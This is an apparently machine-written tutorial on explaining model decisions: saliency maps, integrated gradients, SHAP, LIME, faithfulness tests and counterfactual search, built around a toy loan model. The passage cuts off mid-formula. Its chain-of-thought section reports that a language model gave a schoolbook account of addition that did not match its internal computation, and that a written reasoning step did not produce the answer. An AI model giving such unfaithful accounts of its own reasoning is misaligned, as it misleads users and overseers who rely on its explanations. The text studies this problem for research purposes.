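# Explaining model decisions with text, saliency maps, counterfactuals and rules: how to produce, score and enforce faithful explanations

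## What an explanation of a model's decision is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. A model here is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, a chest scan or a question, into an output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit the examples in the training data. A large neural network has billions of weights, and a list of them would not tell a loan applicant why the bank turned her down. Explanation methods therefore produce something much shorter: a shaded picture, a changed example, a rule or a few sentences.

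An explanation that short leaves things out, and it can also be wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations, and points out that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input. So it is safest to treat an explanation as a claim about the model that can be checked. This applies both to the developer looking for a bug and to the applicant, who in some places has a legal right to a reason.

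### A loan model small enough to read

Take a lender whose model knows three things about each applicant: whether income is high (I), whether debt is low (L) and whether the job is stable (J). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes a score,

s = 0.2 + 0.2L + 0.2J + 0.3IL

and approves the loan when s is at least 0.5. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight different applicants, so the model's entire behaviour fits in a table.

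| Applicant (I,L,J) | High income | Low debt | Stable job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0.4 | refuse |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0.4 | refuse |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 0.7 | approve |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 0.4 | refuse |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0.6 | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

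The last term of the formula, the product 0.3IL, equals 0.3 only when income is high and debt is low. High income on its own adds nothing, so 000 and 100 have the same score. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

The applicant who wants an explanation is encoded as 100, meaning that she has a high income, her debt is not low, and she has no stable job. The model gives her a score of 0.2 and refuses her.

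### Four forms of reply

One kind of explanation is a saliency map, which displays an attribution (a number for how much a feature contributed) over each part of the input. Changing the applicant's three entries one at a time moves the score by 0 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.2 for the job, so a map built from these changes would shade debt darkest and leave income blank. For a scan, the map is a heatmap, and for a text, it is a set of highlighted words.

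Another reply is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that gets a different decision, such as "with low debt you would have had the loan", which row 110 confirms. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that the word has a different meaning in the study of causation. To work out what would have happened if the applicant had found a stable job, a causal analyst also has to ask whether the job would have reduced her debt. A counterfactual explanation usually comes from just editing the form and running the model again.

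An extracted rule states a condition under which the model always, or nearly always, decides the same way, for instance "the model refuses everyone whose debt is not low". Rules often come from a surrogate, a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the complex one. A written explanation gives the reason in ordinary language, for instance "refused for lack of a stable job". When a language model writes one about its own output, it is called a self-explanation.

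These forms overlap. Dembinsky and colleagues sort explanations into five types. They group counterfactuals with other explanations by example, such as typical members of a class, and treat concepts, the human-readable patterns that researchers find inside a network, as a separate type. They also note that LIME, a widely used method, takes two forms because it fits a small surrogate model around a single input and then reads attributions off it. They don't count a sentence that a template fills in from attributions as a genuine written explanation, since the underlying attributions are what needs checking. That seems right, because wrong attributions make the sentence wrong however well it is written.

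### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two are easy to confuse because local explanations often sound general.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) measures how often the model makes the same decision when the features named in an explanation are held at the applicant's values and the other features are drawn at random. For applicant 100, if debt is held at "not low", all four matching rows (000, 100, 001, 101) end in refusal, so the probability is 1 and debt alone explains her case completely. If only her high income is held fixed and every row is equally likely, the model refuses half the time.

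Debt settled the earlier applicant's case, but it only partly explains why applicant 110 gets the loan. The model approves three of the four rows with low debt and refuses 010, so the probability drops to 0.75. A correct global explanation needs all three features, because the model approves when debt is low and at least one of the other two conditions holds. The paper makes the same point with its own loan example, where income adequately explains one applicant's decision but is a poor guide to the model, whose outcomes depend on interactions.

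### Reasons written before the answer and after it

Saliency maps and counterfactuals usually come from a separate method applied after the model has made its decision. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such post-hoc methods with intrinsic interpretability, where a model's structure lets a person read the model directly, as with the loan formula. Language models complicate this division because they can write out reasons while working toward an answer.

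A language model is a network trained to continue text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. The prompt is the text the model receives at the start, such as instructions, a question or worked examples, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, including both prompt and output, that the model can take into account at once. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples.

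A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical response calculates the third side (√(25 + 144) = 13 cm), adds the three sides, and gives 30 cm. Many people read such text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that, in a sample of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, 21.7% base a central claim on that reading.

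Each token depends on the ones before it, so it matters a great deal whether the answer or the explanation comes first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. Here x is the input, y is the answer and z is the explanation, and "y ~ p(y | x)" means that y is sampled from the model's probabilities for an answer, given x.

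- Predict, then explain: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y).
- Explain, then predict: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z).

In the first order, the model produces the answer y without using the explanation z, so the explanation cannot have affected the answer. In the second order, the explanation could have affected the answer but may not have.

### Faithful or only plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the two terms that most later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

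A stable job would not have changed the model's decision on applicant 100. Row 101 has the same income and debt but a stable job, and the model still refuses, with a score of 0.4. The explanation "refused for lack of a stable job" is nevertheless very plausible, because lenders do care about jobs and applicant 100 does not have a stable one. An applicant who believed it, spent a year finding a permanent job and reapplied would be refused again.

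The explanation has some basis, because a stable job would have raised her score by 0.2 points. But it would not have got her the loan, and the original sentence is vague enough to suggest that it would. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable when a concrete run of the model can settle whether it is true. One run on 101 settles the claim about getting the loan, but no single run can settle "debt mattered more than income" until somebody defines "mattered more".

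Faithful explanations can also be implausible. A well-paid applicant will find "Your high income had no effect on the decision" absurd, even though it is correct for 100.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the person who acts on the explanation. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, accompanied by an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

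### Describing the cause and being the cause

Faithfulness can be divided further for written explanations. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the text. Its follow-up by the same group, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), explains that only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful, though an explanation written afterwards can still describe the decision correctly.

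Suppose a language model makes the loan decisions. It refuses applicant 100 and then writes "the debt was too high". If the debt did cause the refusal, the sentence has explanatory faithfulness, but it cannot have causal faithfulness because the model wrote it after deciding. Suppose instead that the model reasons before deciding, and that something in the applicant's name makes it more likely to write "employment looks insecure", from which it concludes that it should refuse. Deleting that line changes the answer, so the answer depends on the text, but the text omits the influence of the name.

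Real models fail in both ways. Barez and colleagues recount a case that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the network used a kind of lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside other features that calculate the sum. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model did not describe this process and instead gave the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. In another case, the written reasoning comes before the answer. A chain of thought gives a triangle's third side as 16, then adds 13 without comment and reaches the correct perimeter, so the answer cannot have come from the step as written.

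The 2024 paper introduces the causal kind as a further requirement beyond the explanatory kind, but its appendix gives good reasons to measure the two separately. A capable model may solve a task without needing its written reasoning. A model could also come to use words differently from people, so that its answer depends on the text but a human reader learns nothing true from it.

Barez and colleagues set more conditions. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call these conditions jointly necessary but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. The concession seems right, since a faithful report of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. They require the text to identify the important causes and how they fit together, but not to list every internal computation.

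### No answer key

Everything above about applicant 100 was easy to check because the formula is on the page. A large network's developer has its weights, but no one can yet turn them into a complete and readable account of why the network gave a particular answer. Without such an account, there is nothing to check an explanation against. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes ground-truth explanations as "not practically observable".

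Asking people to grade explanations does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when a heatmap highlights a region that looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong region or the method misreported a sound model. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, because a flawed method can produce one for a flawed model.

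An explanation also isn't faithful just because it helps people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every heatmap misrepresented the model's reasoning.

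The remaining option is to test faithfulness through a proxy, which means measuring something observable that should hold if the explanation is faithful. The most common method is to change the input and see how the model's answer changes. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in age and for whom a language model gives different answers about heart disease. Age evidently affected the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Their test builds on this idea by measuring how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's other answers. Other researchers intervene inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes the concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

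Researchers disagree about how much a proxy can establish. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests which only change inputs and read outputs measure self-consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness, because they ignore the model's internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that input, and the explanation can be checked against that fact. They are right about the inputs that were changed, but this check misses causes that nobody thought to vary.

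Researchers sometimes create reference explanations to score against, by building a model simple enough to read or a dataset in which the right explanation is supposedly known. Scoring against such datasets is the most popular approach in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications using it. When the reference explanations come from human annotators, though, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies, because the annotations record what people think the model should have used. If the model used something else, a faithful explanation will be marked wrong.

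## Making and checking saliency maps

Any error in the attributions behind a saliency map also appears in the map. Common attribution methods differ in how many passes through the model they need, from one to thousands, and in whether they need the model's weights or only its outputs. They also compare the input with different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the map as much as the choice of method.

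### Gradients and integrated gradients

The attribution that takes the least compute is the input gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. Neural network software computes slopes by working from the output back to the input, and one backward pass gives a number for every pixel or word. The applicant can't run this pass because it requires the model's weights, which only the bank has.

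The loan formula takes only 0s and 1s, but we can calculate its slopes if we let I, L and J take values in between. The slope is 0.3L for income, 0.2 + 0.3I for debt and 0.2 for the job. For applicant 100, the slopes are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, the same numbers we get by changing her entries one at a time. The two calculations agree because the formula is a straight line in each feature when the others are held fixed.

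Neural networks rarely have that property. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

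Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the map should explain. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and accumulates the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, i is the feature's index, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution to x is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

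In practice, software computes the gradient at a series of points and adds up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise checking that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Their baseline is a black image for pictures and an all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network.

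Researchers have used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" pushed the model towards expecting a yes or no.

### Hiding parts of the input

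Occlusion doesn't require access to the model's weights. It covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, so it needs one run for each part. It can miss features that substitute for each other. The loan model approves applicant 111 and still approves her without the high income (011) or without the stable job (110), but refuses her if she has neither (010). If we remove one feature at a time and look only at the decisions, neither feature seems to matter.

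LIME hides parts in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They switch off random subsets, run the model on each altered input z, and fit a simple surrogate g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates, for instance by capping the number of words. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

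The surrogate depends heavily on the weighting π. If π includes only applicant 100 and her three nearest neighbours (000, 110 and 101), the best linear fit to the loan model is 0.2 + 0.5L + 0.2J, so income has a coefficient of 0. If π weights all eight rows equally, the best fit is 0.125 + 0.15I + 0.35L + 0.2J. Income's coefficient is now 0.15, and the surrogate scores the applicant at 0.275, although her real score is 0.2.

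*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear surrogate can output any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Fitting the surrogate to logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, removes this mismatch, but its coefficients then describe changes in a quantity further from the decision.

LIME works with any model whose outputs are available. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs, while an image network took about ten minutes. Their best-known example is a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, a flaw that could not be seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22%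 of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the idea to features under the name SHAP. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with the factorials makes φᵢ an average over every order in which one could switch the features from baseline to applicant.

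Baseline 111 differs from applicant 100 only in debt and job. Changing debt first moves the score from 0.9 to 0.4, and then changing the job moves it to 0.2. Changing the job first moves the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and then changing debt moves it to 0.2. In either order, debt contributes −0.5 and the job −0.2, which together account for the whole gap of 0.7.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The attributions add up to the output. An absent feature gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual weighting violates at least one of these properties, but a different weighting makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values, a method called Kernel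 SHAP. The theorem assumes a given way of filling in missing features, so it doesn't establish what "absent" should mean.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because M features have 2ᴹ subsets, which is 8 for the loan model and over a billion for 30 features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows, although a variant called Tree SHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to speed up the calculation. For other models, software samples subsets or orders. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that even one order needs 10,000 runs for a 100 × 100 picture with each pixel as a feature.

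Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example where integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either number alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

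### The baseline is part of the question

Here are the Shapley values for applicant 100, whose score is 0.2, against four baselines. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers in every row.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 000 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Average over all eight rows | 0.475 | +0.0375 | −0.2125 | −0.1 |

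All four rows are correct. Baseline 111 compares her with somebody who has everything in order, and her lower score is mostly due to debt. Baseline 000 compares her with somebody who has none of the three, and their scores are the same, so there is no difference to divide among the features. A bank that picked 000 could truthfully report that none of her features had any effect, which would be useless to her.

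The row for 010 is easy to misread. Income gets +0.15, yet lowering her income would leave her score at exactly 0.2. The credit comes from one of the two orders, in which income rises while debt is still low and the interaction term adds 0.3. It is calculated by moving from another applicant's values to hers, so it doesn't show what would happen if her own income changed.

The baseline is easy to forget with images because the software supplies one. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is black. If the model reacted to a black patch on a scan, the map could not show it.

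The choice of class to explain matters in the same way. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may separate the two breeds without explaining why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. Most saliency methods support only the first question, and a viewer with the second in mind will misread the map.

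### Maps from inside the network

Maps of single pixels tend to be speckled. Grad-CAM avoids this by working inside a convolutional network, an image model that slides small pattern detectors across the picture. Each detector, or channel, k produces a grid Aᵏ recording how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids from the last such layer and calculate

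αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where y is the score of the chosen class and Z is the number of cells in a grid. The weight αₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to channel k. The map adds up the weighted grids, and ReLU discards cells that count against the class.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs access to the network's internals. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights a different animal depending on the class, whereas two older gradient methods gave nearly the same picture for both. However, the map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in the networks they mainly used.

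Current language models and many image models are transformers, in which attention weights control how much each token or image patch draws on the others. Displaying these weights as a saliency map takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes them. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that neither map depends on the class being explained.

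Attention weights show where information could flow, but not what the information was or what later layers did with it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jain and Wallace showing that very different attention weights can produce similar predictions. A display of the weights is therefore weak evidence about what caused a prediction.

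### Attributions for the tokens of a language model

For a language model, the features are the tokens in the context, and the output is usually the logit of the next token. Each generated token has its own attributions, so explaining a long answer requires many maps or a way to combine them.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute how strongly a small change to each token's embedding would affect a chosen aspect of the prediction, which can be the logit of one word, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's confidence. One backward pass covers every token in the context. In one example, the map traced LLaMA-3.2 1B's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". They tested the method by removing highly rated tokens, using six LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models on two text benchmarks. The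 versions based on the whole distribution or on confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations.

Gradients require the weights, which rules out closed commercial models for anyone outside the company. Shilpika and colleagues use only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. They score a prompt token by

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

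They handle "unknown" by averaging over the other tokens that could stand in that position, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the prompt. This avoids giving the model a sentence with a missing token. The full average covers the entire vocabulary, which is tens of thousands of tokens or more for current models. The probabilities are easy to get from a model that runs locally, but often not from a chatbot.

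### Scrambling the model and altering the input

A minimal test for weeding out bad saliency maps is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. The random network has learned nothing, so its map should look different. If it doesn't, the method is probably tracing outlines in the picture. Poolpol and colleagues credit this sanity check to Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2018 that some saliency methods were insensitive to the weights. A map that passes can still highlight the wrong things, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

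Deletion and insertion curves test the ranking of features. Deletion removes the most highly rated pixels first and tracks the model's confidence. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most highly rated pixels first, so a large area is good. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write the deletion score as

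D = (1/|Q|) Σ p(x with its top q replaced)

where p is the probability of the predicted class and Q is a list of fractions q, such as 10%, 30% and so on. The insertion score has the same form but replaces the bottom q.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are common for text. They take a rationale r, for instance the ten highest-rated words, and compare the model's probability for its original answer with and without it:

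- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing it lowers the model's confidence a lot, and sufficiency close to zero, meaning that keeping only the rationale barely lowers confidence. In the loan model, we can use 1 − s as the confidence in a refusal, which is 0.8 for applicant 100, and remove a feature by resetting it to its value in baseline 111. If debt is the rationale, removing it leaves confidence at 0.3 and keeping only debt leaves it at 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.2. If the job is the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.5, so debt is the better rationale on both measures.

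Infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It changes the input by a random amount d, uses the attributions φ to predict the effect on the output, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[ (d·φ − (f(x) − f(x − d)))² ]

For applicant 100, the gradient attributions (0, 0.5, 0.2) correctly predict the scores of all the other rows except 010 and 011, where income and debt both change. The predictions fail there because one number per feature cannot represent the interaction between income and debt. Swapping the debt and job attributions doubles the average error across the eight rows.

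### Inputs the model has never seen

These input tests can't show why a model's confidence drops. If blacking out half a scan lowers confidence, the blackened pixels may have held the evidence, or the model may just handle half-black scans badly. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, adding that they could not find an empirical test that distinguished errors in the map from errors in the model or errors caused by the test itself. The loan model avoids this problem because all eight rows describe ordinary applicants, but a photograph with thousands of missing pixels, or a sentence with every third word gone, is usually unlike anything in the training data.

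One response is to remove the highly rated features from the training images as well, train a new model on what remains and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on such images, so a drop can no longer be explained by their being unfamiliar. Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues used this approach and found that several attribution methods performed close to random. But the approach requires a new training run for each method and each amount of removal. It also evaluates a different model, which may learn to rely on whatever the removal left behind, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original decision.

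For text, a softer removal test zeroes each token's embedding at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution, and measures how far the next-token distribution shifts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that the resulting scores can be misleading. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while most established methods kept about 20. Random attributions then beat those methods on the sufficiency version of the score, apparently because they left the model more text.

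Huang and Chan corrected the score so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words, and compared methods on a Llama and a Mistral model. On short sentiment examples, random attributions had the best comprehensiveness score for one model and the second best for the other. Across methods, an advantage over random attributions appeared only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods misrank the top words or the models just need the surrounding context.

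### A test on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters on medical images. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 scans and tested it on 116. Its accuracy over the three classes was a mediocre 57%, though it was better at recognising malignant cases.

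They then ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on seven saliency methods and a random ordering, removing the image in steps of 5%. In three versions of the test, they overwrote the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of any real scan in the test set. The fourth version, attention masking, excluded the removed patches from the transformer's attention calculation, so the model got no information from them.

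| Removed patches become | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Masked from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, which makes the map specific to a class. With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beats random order, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap is much larger. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two, but the score for random order rises from 0.355 to 0.512 (lower is better). This is probably because black patches sharply reduce the model's confidence wherever they fall, so even a random order scores well. Testing with black patches alone could have made Grad-CAM look worthless on this model.

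Looking at the maps would not have helped, because on a malignant example every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM scored better than most of the others despite having the most diffuse map. Some of Grad-CAM's lead also came from being given the class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, to compare it fairly with plain attention maps, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the attention maps' score. They tested one weak model on one dataset, so the ranking of methods may not carry over. The effect of black patches is a better reason for caution, since deletion tests usually replace patches with zeros, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) note in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. A later section discusses more generally why scores rank explanations differently.

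### A good score by a different route

Even a clean removal test measures only the model's output. Zhang and McMillan asked whether a map could score well because the model reached the right answer on the altered image in a different way than on the original. They developed a method that adjusts a map directly to maximise its insertion score. On ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, the method scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

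For each of 3,000 photographs, they then switched off the network's channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the original prediction. They stopped when that probability had halved and repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If the highlighted pixels worked through the same channels as the full photograph, the insertion score should have dropped a lot. Grad-CAM kept 43% of its score and the adjusted maps kept 82%, so most of the adjusted maps' success did not depend on the channels behind the original prediction. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels barely changed any method's score.

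Their other test gave the method an all-black image and a target class. The method got ResNet50 to predict that class in 97% of cases through the masking pattern alone. Since the image was blank, the map could not have been explaining anything in it.

Zhang and McMillan's fix blocks any adjustment that pushes the network's internal values further from those of the original photograph. With this fix, the insertion score falls to 0.590 and the surviving share to 42%, about the same as Grad-CAM's. The unrestricted maps also had unusually bad deletion scores, so running both the insertion and deletion tests would have raised suspicion. The internal check is also limited, because switching off channels can put the network into an unnatural state, nobody knows what surviving share should count as a failure, and a version for a vision transformer did not clearly separate the adjusted maps from ordinary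 ones.

Researchers now deliberately optimise the scores used to check saliency maps. Møller and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps with good insertion curves, so each new map is fast to compute. They report that the maps also pass weight randomisation and do well on other measures, but none of those checks compares the internal route with the original one.

### What attributions cannot tell a user

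Even if a map passes every test above, an applicant may not be able to use it to predict what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that is both complete, as defined earlier, and linear can guarantee a correct prediction. This includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

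The theorem concerns a user who looks at the attribution of one feature and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is her guaranteed chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same for the other. Guessing without looking at the attributions already achieves equality. A coin flip, for example, gives 0.5 for both.

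The proof needs three conditions. The feature must vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues state that the result extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood, as ordinary neural networks are. Purely linear models are too rigid, and the attributions do work for them. The theorem does not cover the yes-or-no loan model, though the +0.15 for income against baseline 010 is the same kind of failure.

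An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how the model responds to a small change in a feature. Suppose a model has one feature, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). Two models can have the same outputs at both points, and so the same attribution, even if one is still rising at 1 and the other has peaked earlier and is falling. Raising the feature slightly would then increase the first model's output and decrease the second's.

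So a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

A guarantee for every possible model is hard to meet, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets tested whether attributions could be used to infer if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Gradients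 do have a guarantee for small enough changes, because they measure the slope of the output.

The attributions are still true despite the theorem. Against baseline 111, −0.5 is exactly debt's share of the gap in the applicant's score, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if the debt changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer that question. A single run on 110 shows the loan applicant whether low debt would have been enough. In a harder example, they ask whether a 5% change to ten pixels where a hospital watermark appears on an X-ray moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that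 change together, so this brute-force approach suits narrow questions much better than questions about a whole image.

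## Finding counterfactual examples

Running the model on the inputs that would settle a question is easy for applicant 100, because she has three yes-or-no features and only seven alternatives. A real loan application has dozens of fields, many of them numbers, so a program has to search for a changed version that the model would approve. When the purpose is to tell someone how to get a better decision, researchers call the result algorithmic recourse. (Language models can also write counterfactuals about their own answers, which a later section covers.)

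### The search as a formula

Most search methods, as Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Training*, are variations on a formulation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell published in 2017. It looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

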